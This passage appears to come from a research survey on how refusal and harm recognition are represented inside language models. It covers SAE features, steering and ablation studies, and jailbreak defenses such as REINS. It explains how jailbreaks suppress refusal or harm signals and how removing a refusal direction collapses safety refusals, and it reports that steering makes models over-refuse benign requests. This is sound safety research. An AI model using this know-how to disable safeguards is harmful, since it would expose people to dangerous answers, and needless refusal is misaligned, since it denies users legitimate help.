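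The informative cases are the harmful instructions that the model accepts and the harmless ones that it refuses. At the end of the instruction, accepted harmful instructions have states similar to those of refused harmful ones, so the states are grouped by harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, their states are closer to those of accepted harmless instructions, so the grouping reflects what the model is about to do. Wrongly refused harmless instructions likewise move from the harmless group to the refused group. This agrees with Yeo and colleagues' observation that refusal features are most active on the closing tokens.

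The token position therefore matters in studies of mistaken refusals. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* describes wrongly refused prompts as lying among those the model answers. This matches the pattern Zhao and colleagues found at the end of the instruction, but not the one they found at the end of the prompt.

The harmfulness direction is the model's average internal state at the end of harmful instructions minus its average state at the end of harmless ones. In Llama 2, this direction is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But adding either direction on a harmless prompt can make the model refuse, so the refusals alone do not show that the two directions have different roles.

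Zhao and colleagues designed a question for which recognizing harm and producing refusal words should lead to different answers. In an example from their conference slides, a user wants to make a cake, and the model must answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. It normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No".

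The change to "Certainly" is the stronger evidence, because a direction that only promoted refusal words would have made "Certainly" less likely. The unchanged "No" is ambiguous, because the refusal direction may leave the model's judgment alone or may just promote the word "No". A second example in the slides suggests that it promotes the word. When the user wants to make a bomb, the model answers "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changes this to "No", although the direction should not make a bomb seem harmless.

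A reader raised this problem in the comments on a blog post about the work, also called *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. The researchers replied that the refusal direction seems to act shallowly, by making the model produce words that express refusal, which may differ from deciding not to answer. A refusal feature could be equally shallow. If it promotes "cannot" and "no", counting refusal phrases will make it appear to cause refusals even in answers that do not decline anything.

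The post also reports that harmfulness directions vary between kinds of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. Yeo and colleagues similarly found harm features specific to each category and refusal features shared across categories. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful instructions hardly changed its internal representation of harmfulness. A harm feature can therefore be fully active in a model that no longer refuses, so its activity is not evidence that the model will refuse.

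*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that a multilingual model represents harm and refusal largely separately. The model's direction for harm is nearly the same in every language tested, with cosine similarities of about 0.90 to 0.95. That direction is almost at right angles to the change in the model's state that accompanies refusal, with a cosine between −0.10 and 0.10. This separation helps explain how the model can recognise harm equally well across languages but refuse unevenly. Adding the harm direction once in the middle of the model affected refusal words, but the effect died out before the output, so a harm signal does not always lead to refusal.

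*HARC* (2026) compares three jailbreak methods by their effect on the model's state as it reads the prompt. One suppresses the refusal signal and leaves the harmfulness signal intact, another suppresses harmfulness while activating refusal, and the third suppresses both. With two of these methods, both signals become strong again once the model is writing its harmful answer, but too late to stop it. A refusal feature can therefore be active throughout a harmful answer, and finding one there does not mean it helped produce the answer.

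### Adding a harm feature to a harmless request

Turning features down shows what a refusal depends on. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) instead looked for features that can trigger one. They gave the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B three harmless requests that could sound suspicious: a strategy for hugging a person, how to run a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium, and how to get a client to transfer money for a service. The model answered all three.

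For each request, they calculated which changes to the model's state in an early layer would most increase its later projection onto the refusal direction. They then looked for SAE features whose decoder directions pointed the same way. For the hugging request, the leading features included one for sexual content; for the laboratory request, one for infectious disease; and for the payment request, one for scams. Features that pointed the opposite way on the hugging request represented greetings, farewells and social gestures. An innocent reading of the request thus seems to have its own features, which push against refusal.

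Adding one of the harm features while the model read the request led to a refusal that matched the feature. With the scam feature added to the payment request, the model declined to explain how to scam people. With the refusal direction added instead, the model still declined, but it described asking for payment as a legitimate business practice. The scam feature apparently changed what the model took the request to be about, while the refusal direction made it decline the request as written.

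The text of a refusal is weak evidence of its cause, however. A commenter pointed out that a model seems to decide to refuse first and write a justification afterwards. The gradients and interventions avoid this problem because they directly measure the effect on the refusal direction or the answer. But Lee and colleagues wrote the three requests by hand and chose the early layer arbitrarily. They also strengthened features that may normally be inactive on such requests, so their results show that these features can cause a refusal, but not that they cause the model's usual refusals.

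### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, impossible to answer or beyond their abilities. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 categories of refusal in three chat models. The categories included refusing to help with crime, give professional advice, answer ambiguous questions and act as if the model had a body. Each category had its own direction. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles.

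Adding any of these directions nevertheless made the models refuse all kinds of prompts more often. In Gemma, each one raised the refusal rate from 50% to at least 92% on prompts that called for refusal and to at least 93% on benign prompts. The wording of the refusals depended on the direction. A direction from requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it is not human, while a direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions work like a single control for whether the model refuses and differ mainly in how they make it refuse.

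The strength of the intervention may explain part of this uniformity. Six of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse every test prompt, so their refusal rates could no longer differ. However, the directions for refusals unrelated to safety reached a 100% refusal rate more gradually.

Removing directions showed more of a difference. Joad and colleagues report that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in the other categories. On a test pool covering all 11 categories, however, removing the same direction changed only 2% to 14% of refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the first result because six of the categories concern safety or content policy. A direction common to all categories accounted for most refusals in all three models, which is better evidence for a shared component.

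The SAE features also suggest a shared component. Joad and colleagues ranked features by how much more often they are active before a refusal than before a normal answer. They found a small core of features across the categories and many others specific to one subject or style, such as legal disclaimers. The labels of some core features depended on the prompts. They looked like harm features in a data set of harmful requests, but like features for the model's limitations in one that includes impossible requests.

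A feature that is active whenever the model is about to decline would get both the harm label and the refusal label. Someone who had seen only the harmful requests would probably call it a harm feature. Harmless but impossible requests, such as asking the model to smell a flower, are therefore a useful control for any supposed harm-recognition feature. If the feature is just as active on these requests as on harmful ones, it probably represents declining more than harm.

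### Features that change role in safety training

Yeo and colleagues used SAEs from base models, yet these SAEs contained features that control refusal in chat models. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, arguing that training a base model into a chat model mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones.

Researchers compared Gemma-2-2B with its chat version, using the same SAE, trained on the base model, for both. For each version, they ranked the SAE's features by how much more active each was on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. Only five of the top 64 features were the same. Since the SAE was shared, this means the chat version used largely different features from the base model when it processed harmful instructions.

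They then combined each set of 64 features into an approximation of the refusal direction. The approximation from the chat version's features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the real direction, so it captured only about a quarter of that direction's squared length. The one from the base version's features had a cosine similarity of 0.34. Removing the chat version's approximation from the chat model still lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the real direction did. Removing the base version's approximation lowered the share only to about 70%.

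Adding the approximation based on the chat features made the chat model refuse about half of the harmless requests, while the other approximation had almost no effect. Some of the difference between the two feature sets may come from the prompt format. The chat version received the instructions in its chat template and the base version received them as plain text, so the researchers compared states at different kinds of token. Running both versions on the same plain text would show how much of the difference remains.

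If features do change roles in this way, labels derived from a base model may be out of date for the chat model. Yeo and colleagues' "advertising" feature could be an example. Its label may be accurate for ordinary text, but safety training may have made the feature active before refusals too. This is a guess, but it is easy to check by comparing the feature's activity in both models on the same harmful requests.

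### Harm recognition and harmful support

Harm-recognition features and harmful-support features can be active on exactly the same text but have opposite effects. The table sets out the possibilities.

| | Promotes refusal | Promotes a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Active on harmful content** | Harm-recognition feature. Weakening it reduces refusal. | Harmful-support feature. Weakening it reduces harmful answers. |
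| **Active on refusals or safety language** | Refusal feature. Weakening it reduces refusal. | No established example. Weakening it would reduce harmful answers. |

The contexts that activate a feature determine only its row. The REINS audit, for instance, placed most of its features in the top row. A researcher who switched off such features to make a model safer could make it less safe if they were harm-recognition features. Yeo and colleagues' category-specific features belong in the top left cell because turning them down weakened the refusal signal.

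The bottom right cell may not be empty. A model might be more likely to give dangerous instructions after writing that they are "for educational purposes only". A feature that promotes such disclaimers would activate on safety language but support the harmful answer. It would count as a refusal-context feature because of where it activates, and the REINS scoring rules would probably keep it off the harmful-support list.

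The REINS features are the main candidates for the top right cell. They were selected because attribution suggests that they support the opening of a harmful answer. When Ding and colleagues set these features to zero without raising the refusal features, harmful answers became less common, and many of the new outputs were safe but did not refuse. This fits the table, because removing support for a harmful answer need not make the model refuse. Raising only the refusal features produced more refusals but still left many harmful answers.

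The result is evidence that the REINS features support harmful answers as a group, but some of them could be harm-recognition features. The model already answered about 90% of the prompts harmfully, so ablating a feature that promotes refusal could have added only a few harmful answers. Such a feature would be much easier to detect in a model that refuses most of the same prompts.

Evidence at the level of individual weights also supports the distinction. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that matter for harmful answers but little for ordinary tasks. Setting these weights to zero, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's total, sharply reduced harmful answers, even under attacks that bypass refusal. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. Zeroing the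 next-ranked weights or random weights of similar size did not have the same effect.

Conversely, removing weights that matter for refusal left the ability to write harmful answers intact. Psychologists call this pattern, where each ability can be damaged without the other, a double dissociation. If only one ability could be damaged separately, the other may simply be more robust, but a double dissociation rules out that explanation.

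The altered models also refused benign requests more often, including ordinary questions about finance, so some of the removed weights seem to have suppressed refusal. More frequent refusal does not fully explain the drop in harmful answers, which also occurred when the researchers prevented the models from refusing.

Orgad and colleagues also found that weights identified from one type of harm, such as writing malware, matter for unrelated types, such as hate speech. This makes more plausible Ding and colleagues' interpretation that features about drugs and private addresses in the money-laundering case represent a general way of helping with wrongdoing. It does not show that those particular features do, because one weight can affect many features and one feature depends on many weights.

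The separation between harmful answers and ordinary abilities was also much clearer in models with safety training than in base models. Ding and colleagues studied base models, where support for harmful answers may be harder to separate from ordinary abilities. Qwen base models may be a partial exception, since Orgad and colleagues found that these models already refuse some requests and show some of the separation.

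The evidence for the two cells in the top row thus comes from different kinds of model. Yeo and colleagues found harm-recognition features in chat models that refuse most requests that are plainly harmful, while the REINS features come from base models that rarely refuse the GUISE prompts. The changes that Galichin and colleagues report suggest that the same feature could belong in different cells before and after safety training. For example, a feature that helps a base model continue a text about fraud might help the chat version recognize fraud and decline. Researchers could test this by applying one SAE to both versions of a model, ablating the same features in each, and counting refusals and harmful answers.

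## What suppressing or amplifying a feature shows about its role

If researchers suppress or amplify one feature and the model's answers change, the feature must have affected those answers. But the result doesn't show that the feature affects nothing else, or that it could affect the answers without other features.

O'Brien and colleagues say that a feature "mediates" a behavior if "intervening on that feature reliably changes model behavior". Under this definition, the feature can still respond to several unrelated things, and other features can mediate the same behavior.

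This standard is easy to meet. Amplifying the philosophy feature made Phi-3 Mini refuse less. If it does so reliably, the feature mediates refusal by this standard, even though it represents a subject unrelated to refusing.

### Amplifying one refusal feature

In their main experiment, O'Brien and colleagues held their best candidate feature at a high constant value while Phi-3 Mini answered. They tried two strengths, and also tested a system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation, telling the model to consider safety.

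| | No steering | Milder steering | Stronger steering | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe WildGuard requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Unsafe XSTest requests refused | 90.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| Safe XSTest requests refused | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 55.2% |
| Successful multi-turn attacks | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
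| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, and GSM8K is a set of school-level math word problems. In the multi-turn attacks, the attacker works up to the harmful request over several messages.

The feature came from a refusal about a Molotov cocktail, yet steering with it made the model refuse many other kinds of harmful request, so it can reasonably be called a refusal feature. But it did not help the model choose what to refuse. At the stronger setting, refusals of unsafe WildGuard requests rose by 38 percentage points and refusals of safe ones by 62. The unsafe rate had less room to rise, which explains only part of the difference. The signal detection measure d′ allows for such ceilings by converting both rates to positions on a normal curve and taking the distance between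 them. It fell from 1.8 without steering to 1.6 at the weaker setting and 1.3 at the stronger, so the steered model separated safe from unsafe requests less well.

A harm-recognition feature could produce the same pattern. If a harm signal is active on every prompt, the model may treat harmless requests as harmful and decline them, as Gemma did when Lee and colleagues added a scam feature to a question about payment. So amplification alone can't separate the two roles. It would help to ask the steered model whether a request could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did with their directions.

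The extra refusals do not explain the lower exam scores. O'Brien and colleagues found no case of the steered model refusing a benchmark question, but its accuracy fell in every group of subjects, including mathematics, and it became much more likely to answer "C". The damage seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value, whatever it represents. In a control experiment, amplifying the philosophy feature also reduced accuracy, in some cases by more, and one of the resulting answers credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be entangled with general abilities, but the lower scores are poor evidence that refusal and arithmetic share a feature.

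Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed a better trade-off. Amplifying refusal raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard requests from 60% to 80% and of safe ones from 3% to 12%, so d′ barely changed (from 2.1 to 2.0). MMLU accuracy still fell from 68% to 59%. On XSTest's safe questions, the published refusal rate rises from 8% to 60.65%. The same table also lists 60.65% as the steered model's GSM8K accuracy, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

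### How side effects spread

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives a simple account of why steering one feature disturbs others. Steering adds αd to the model's state, where d is the feature's decoder direction and α is the strength. The activation of a later feature j then changes by approximately

Δu_j ≈ α (g_j · d)

where g_j is the gradient of that activation with respect to the state. The change is zero only if g_j and d are at right angles. An SAE has many more features than the state has dimensions, so most steering directions will disturb some later features, and a stronger push will disturb them more. The formula holds only for small changes, and the interventions on Phi-3 Mini were probably well outside that range.

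Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured two side effects, stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently a feature changes the next-token scores across texts. It is calculated as the average absolute cosine similarity between the change in each text and the feature's average change, so a feature whose changes all lie along the same line scores 1. Collateral spread is the number of later features that change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

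Collateral spread and stability were both partly predictable before any steering. Predictors such as the closeness of a feature's decoder direction to those of other features did better than firing frequency in all four models, with average gains of 0.19 to 0.45 in rank correlation. The best single predictor and the benefit of using the predictions both varied between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features that Duan expected to steer cleanly had 26% less collateral spread on new texts than those expected to steer badly, but they were not significantly more stable. In Pythia-70M, the features expected to steer cleanly were more stable but did not have significantly less collateral spread.

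A role that researchers establish for a feature on one kind of prompt may not carry over to another. The stability scores averaged between 0.54 and 0.88 in the groups tested in GPT-2 and Pythia, but only about 0.2 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, even for the features that should have been cleanest. In these two models, the same feature pushed the output in quite different directions depending on the text. Duan sampled features on Wikipedia text and did not select any for refusal, so refusal features may be more consistent.

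### Reading the input and driving the output

Steering can also fail because the chosen feature mainly describes the input. Arad and colleagues call a feature an input feature if the tokens that activate it are also the tokens its decoder direction promotes. An output feature is one that makes its promoted tokens much more likely when amplified. To measure this, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplify the feature. They then compute

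output score = P(with steering) − P(without steering)

P = (1 − r/V) p

Here r is the rank of the highest-ranked promoted token, p is its probability and V is the vocabulary size. If steering moves a token from almost zero probability to first place with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8.

A feature for hair scored 0.81. At moderate strength, it led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at high strength it made the model repeat "hair". The feature for "primary", which makes the model repeat "school", scored close to zero. Testing only at high strength would have shown that both features affect the output, but not that only one of them can guide a coherent sentence.

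Features in the middle layers tended to score low for both roles. A feature with a low output score could still contribute to refusal, because a harm-recognition feature may act through later features. The neutral opening also contains nothing to refuse, so later refusal features might not respond as they would to a harmful request.

When steering with one feature works, steering with others might work too. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal for steering. Features whose directions closely resemble that of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's states, tended to steer about equally well.

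### Suppressing harmful support while amplifying refusal

Ding and colleagues changed two groups of features at once. REINS changed Qwen3.5-4B-Base's answers to the 300 evaluation prompts from GUISE, their collection of disguised harmful requests, as follows.

| | Harmful answers | Refusals | Other safe answers | Collapsed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Random features set to zero | 90.4% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
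| Refusal-SAE | 65.0% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 19.0% |
| CorrSteer-A | 43.7% | 23.7% | 12.3% | 20.3% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| REINS with a prompt gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 8.3% | 2.3% |

CorrSteer-A amplifies features that correlate with the model's own refusals. The results for REINS vary little with the grader. Of two other language models not used to build GUISE, one classified 25.3% of the answers as harmful and 61.0% as refusals, and the other classified 20.0% as harmful and 62.8% as refusals.

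In REINS, suppression alone produced many safe answers that were not refusals, while amplification alone mainly added refusals. These separate effects are better evidence for two different roles than the small overlap between the lists.

The random control is weaker than it looks because most of the features it sets to zero would already be at zero, as in Yeo and colleagues' control. It zeroes 14 random features, matching the 12 suppressed and two amplified in REINS, but on an average token fewer than 0.1 of the 14 would be active. The control is evidence that running the model with the SAE attached does little harm, but not that suppressing 12 other active features would leave the harmful answers intact.

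REINS also selects features for their contribution to the opening of the model's own answer, and suppressing such features might disrupt any answer, harmful or not. A stricter control would apply the same selection to harmless prompts and suppress the 12 features that best support the opening of each harmless answer. If the model then abandoned those answers just as often, "answer support" would be a better name than "harmful support".

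Results on the other collections of harmful prompts show why collapsed text should be counted separately. On AdvBench, a collection of direct harmful requests, CorrSteer-A reduced harmful answers from 49.1% to zero, but every output was unusable. REINS kept harmful answers below 7% on all three outside benchmarks, with refusals above 70% and collapse at or below 5.6%.

Results were weaker on other models. In Qwen3.5-2B-Base, harmful answers fell from 88.7% to 24.8%, but refusals rose to only 43.9%, and 12.8% of outputs collapsed. In Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model, REINS reduced harmful answers from 82.0% to 51.7% and raised refusals from 3.0% to 21.3%. The best baseline left 60.0% of answers harmful, so REINS had a much smaller advantage on this model. It is unclear whether the difference comes from the model, its SAEs or the selected features.

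### The costs and the prompt gate

If the suppressed features supported only harmful answers, suppressing them should have little effect on harmless tasks. Ding and colleagues tested this by applying the interventions built for the harmful prompts to 100 ordinary multiple-choice questions. REINS changed 26.4% of the 4B model's answers, while intervening on random features changed 1.0%. Accuracy fell by only about five points because many of the changed answers were already wrong.

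Open-ended writing declined more, with the average score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, falling from 7.25 to 3.15. On the harmless requests that GUISE pairs with its harmful ones, refusals rose from 3.7% to 22.3%. If the model had also refused 22.3% of the MT-Bench questions, scored 1 on each and answered the rest as well as before, its average would have been about 5.9. Most of the drop in score must therefore come from worse answers, unless REINS caused many more refusals on MT-Bench than on the paired requests.

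These figures show that the two parts of REINS together affect much more than harmful answers. Because the figures combine the effects of both parts, they do not show how much of the damage comes from the harmful-support features.

A prompt gate removes nearly all of these side effects. It averages the SAE features over the prompt, compares the result with the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and runs REINS only if the two are similar enough. It activated REINS on 99.3% of the harmful evaluation prompts and 4.3% of the paired harmless ones. With the gate, the MT-Bench score was 7.22 and the model refused 4.7% of the paired harmless requests.

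This is a large improvement for a working safeguard. The gate makes the system selective by not intervening on most harmless prompts, but it does not make the features themselves more specific. A researcher who saw only the gated results could easily conclude that suppressing "harmful support" has almost no side effects.

### A baseline that made harmful answers more common

Ding and colleagues credit their "Refusal-SAE" baseline to O'Brien and colleagues. However, the baseline suppresses features that are more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, whereas O'Brien and colleagues amplified features that were active during a refusal. The baseline's poor results are therefore weak evidence of how O'Brien's method would perform on disguised requests.

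The baseline is still informative about harm-related features. On AdvBench, it raised the rate of harmful answers from 49.1% to 66.5%, which is consistent with an increase from 85 to 115 of 173 prompts. On JailbreakBench, the rate rose from 53.3% to 63.3%. On HarmBench, it fell slightly, from 57.0% to 52.3%, and 12.1% of the outputs collapsed.

One possible explanation, which Ding and colleagues did not test, is that the baseline suppressed features that help the model recognize harm. Such features would be among those more active on harmful prompts, and without them the model would be less likely to refuse. This explanation also fits the different result on GUISE, where the unsteered model refused only 3.7% of the prompts and so had few refusals to lose.

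Other explanations are possible. AdvBench has no paired harmless prompts, so the researchers used generic "refusal intent" prompts for the comparison, which may have selected quite different features. The baseline also pushes activations below zero, which never happens in normal use, so its effect is not simply that of removing the features. Chance can also produce large changes on the smaller benchmarks. Random features raised harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 53.3% to 73.3%, but these percentages are consistent with a sample of only 30 prompts, in which the difference would be six answers.

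Comparing the answers prompt by prompt would help show whether the baseline removed harm recognition. If it did, most of the 30 additional harmful answers on AdvBench should come from prompts that the unsteered model had refused. Ablating the same features on paired prompts, without pushing them below zero, would be a cleaner test.

### Steering the same features in both directions

General damage from steering can be mistaken for a feature's specific effect. If amplifying a "harmful" feature makes an answer worse, the feature may promote harm, or the steering may have disrupted the text. Suppressing the feature as well helps distinguish the two, because if the feature promotes harm, suppressing it should make answers better.

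Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in *ScopeSAE*. For each token, their SAE learns from whichever layer has the highest attribution to the model's next-token prediction. They used a data set of human preferences to select features that were more active on helpful responses and features that were more active on harmful ones, then amplified and suppressed both kinds. GPT-4o compared each steered response with the original, and the table shows how often it preferred the steered one.

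| | Amplify helpful | Suppress helpful | Amplify harmful | Suppress harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | Above 50% | Below 50% | Below 50% | Above 50% |
| ScopeSAE | 62.5% | 35.0% | 35.7% | 62.9% |
| TopK SAE | 26.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| ReLU SAE | 38.0% | 50.0% | 38.0% | 46.0% |

Only ScopeSAE's features show the expected pattern. The two standard SAEs never exceed a 50% win rate, even when the intervention should have improved the answer, as would be expected if steering mostly damaged the text. Researchers who had amplified only the ReLU SAE's harmful features would have found a win rate of 38% and might have taken it as confirmation of the label.

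The rates for the standard SAEs are all multiples of 2%, which suggests only 50 comparisons per condition. At that sample size, a feature with no effect would usually score between about 36% and 64%. If the ScopeSAE samples are of similar size, its four results are convincing together but not individually. GPT-4o also judged which response was better overall, so the response it preferred was not necessarily less harmful. These features are candidates for harmful support, but researchers would have to count harmful answers and refusals separately to confirm that role.

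### Pairing a request with its disguised version

A better-matched comparison can make the selected features more specific. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compare a harmful request with the same request inside a jailbreak, a longer prompt that tries to get around the model's safety training. They look only at the request's own words, which are identical in both prompts. For each feature, they compute

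difference = mean activation on the plain request − mean activation on the same tokens inside the jailbreak

The researchers compare each feature's average activation on a plain request with its average on the same request inside a jailbreak. If a feature averages 4 on the plain request and 1 inside the jailbreak, the difference is 3. They repeat this for 2,020 pairs and keep the features that change consistently, correcting for the large number of statistical tests. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same thing, so topic cannot explain which features are selected. During generation, the researchers add a multiple of each selected feature's average difference, which moves the model's state back toward what it would be for the plain request.

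The method reduced harmful answers in four instruction-tuned models, including under types of attack not used in the selection. It often required changing tens to hundreds of features, and Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier SAE steering did poorly partly because it changed only a handful. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' caution about mediation. One feature can shift a model's refusal rate, but restoring its normal response to a harmful request seems to require many.

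In Llama 3.1 8B, all 25 highest-ranked features were less active inside the jailbreak than on the plain request, and only six were active there at all. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks often do more to suppress features that the plain request would activate than to introduce new ones. Yeo and colleagues found something similar for refusal features.

Judging by their labels, however, the selected features do not look like harm-recognition features. The first label concerns freedom of speech and assembly, but others describe musicians, health-conscious drinks and Java classes. The researchers say that single features are still hard to interpret as explanations of behavior.

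Some of these features may be responding to position in the prompt. The 12 highest-ranked ones have nearly the same mean activation on the plain requests, between 10.8 and 11.9, although their labels have almost nothing in common. Features that respond to the beginning of a prompt could produce this pattern, and they could stop activating under a jailbreak because it places other text before the request. Delisle and Tan found extreme first-token activations in many models, including the base version of this one. This explanation is only a guess, but it is easy to test by placing harmless text of the same length before the request. If a feature also stops activating with the harmless text, it is not responding to the jailbreak.

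### SAE features and simpler methods

Even if SAE features affect refusal, simpler methods may have the same effect. Results on general steering have been mixed. Arad and colleagues report scores from AxBench, which tests whether a method can get a model to include a given concept in fluent answers. In the original results for two layers of Gemma-2-9B, SAE features scored 0.19 and 0.14. A direction computed as the difference between two average states scored 0.32 and 0.16, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

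By removing features with low output scores, Arad and colleagues raised their SAE results from 0.29 and 0.39 in their own unfiltered run to 0.55 and 0.47. These are gains of 86% and 21%, smaller than the nearly threefold improvement they describe. The filtered averages exclude concepts whose features were filtered out, while the averages for the other methods apparently include them. Choosing better features helps, but prompting still scored about twice as high.

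SAE features compare more favorably with simple directions for jailbreak defense. Assogba and colleagues measured safety on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means less harmful answers. They allowed each steering method to reduce fluency, MMLU accuracy and instruction following by at most 10 points each. The table also includes a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly, and OpenAI's moderation filter, which blocks prompts it classifies as harmful.

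| | No defense | SAE features | Simple direction | Reminder | Moderation filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 | 78.9 |

SAE features did better than the simple direction in all four models, though only barely in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama, the reminder worked better than either, with almost no loss of abilities. In Qwen, fine-tuning the model to withstand disturbances to its internal states reached 79.5 with a smaller loss of abilities than SAE steering, but it used more training data.

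For all four models, the moderation filter scored highest among the defenses in the table, though fine-tuning of this kind scored higher. The comparison somewhat favors the filter, because the researchers assumed it leaves the model's abilities unchanged and so did not count harmless prompts it might block. Against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, the filter again did better than SAE steering under the 10-point limit. Under a 25-point limit, SAE steering did better than the filter in three of the four models.

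The advantage over the simple direction comes from using the SAE to choose the intervention. Once the researchers have fixed the features and their strengths, this method also steers along a single direction, adding one vector built from those features to the model's state without running the SAE. Token matching and the statistical filter both contributed to the result in Llama, and token matching without an SAE made the simple direction ineffective. This supports using SAE features to find a good direction, even if their labels explain little about why it works.

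Detecting harmful intent is a separate problem, since a feature can reliably indicate harm without affecting the answer. The REINS gate, a detector built from SAE features, separated GUISE's harmful prompts from their harmless partners almost perfectly. In the published examples, however, the harmful prompts are much longer. The money-laundering request has 64 words and describes a situation before asking for a guide, while its harmless partner is a single 22-word question. A gate that averages features over the whole prompt could learn this difference in style as well as intent.

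Ding and colleagues compare REINS with other SAE methods, which doesn't show whether the SAE makes the gate more accurate. A fair comparison with simpler detectors would build the same gate from the model's ordinary states and train a probe on the same prompts, after matching the pairs for length and format. If a probe did equally well, the SAE's remaining advantage would be that researchers can inspect the features behind a decision, which depends on reliable feature labels.

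## Features that are silent, duplicated or missing from the list

Most experiments on refusal start with features that are active on the prompt or the answer. In the five models that Swain and Dutta studied, about 99% of features are inactive on any given prompt. An inactive feature adds nothing to the model's state, so ablating it changes nothing and its attribution is zero. Searches based on activity or attribution therefore miss features that are silent because other features suppress them, even though that silence may be the reason the model gave a harmful answer.

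### Two reasons for silence

A feature is active when the model's state points far enough along the feature's encoder direction. Other features can push the state toward that direction or away from it. Suppose a harm-recognition feature needs a value of 5 to become active. On a question about gardening, the value stays at or below 1. On a harmful request presented as a story, features for crime add 9 and features for fiction subtract 7, which leaves 2. The feature's activation is zero on both prompts, but on the second it would have been active without the fiction features. Swain and Dutta call such a feature suppressed.

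For a feature f and a prompt P, they measure

encoder alignment: α = e_f · r̄(P)

suppression strength: γ = Σ_s |w_s| × ā_s(P), where w_s = d_s · e_f

safety criticality: SC = refusals that become harmful answers when f is ablated / refused prompts tested

Encoder alignment is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector e_f with the model's state, averaged over the prompt. Suppression strength covers the active features s whose decoder directions d_s point against e_f, weighting each by its mean activation ā_s. The three measures are combined in a score called Counterfactual Activation Potential:

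CAP = z_α × z_γ × SC

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which a feature exceeds the average for that model's confirmed features. The score should be high only for features that the input drives, that other features suppress, and that refusal depends on.

α understates how strongly the input drives a suppressed feature, because the state r̄ already includes whatever the suppressors subtracted. In the example, α is 2, although the crime features contributed 9. Adding γ back would give a better measure. A feature with below-average alignment and below-average suppression also gets a positive score, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Six of the ten highest-scoring features in Gemma-3-4B-IT are of this kind, as are six of ten in Qwen3-1.7B and five of ten in Llama-3.2-1B. A high CAP score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is strongly suppressed.

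### Ablating the candidates

Swain and Dutta ablated the 50 candidate features that their activation filter selected in each model. The share whose ablation changed at least one refusal ranged from 78% in Gemma-3-4B-IT to 100% in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. The highest criticality in each model was between 0.54 and 0.83.

One changed refusal in up to 100 prompts is a low threshold. When three language models labeled the same responses, each pair disagreed on 3.5% to 6.4% of the labels for harmful answers, so a single change could be a labeling error. Many candidates are well above this threshold, however, including the ten highest-scoring features in Qwen3-8B, which have criticalities from 0.22 to 0.54.

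The researchers tested each feature only on refused prompts where it was active, since ablating a silent feature does nothing. The result shows that refusal can depend on these features. Testing whether their silence matters requires looking at prompts where they should have been active but were not.

### Jailbreaks that hold features down

Swain and Dutta used PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request. They studied ten features in each of three instruction-tuned models, comparing each feature on the original request, which the model refused, and on the rewrite that succeeded.

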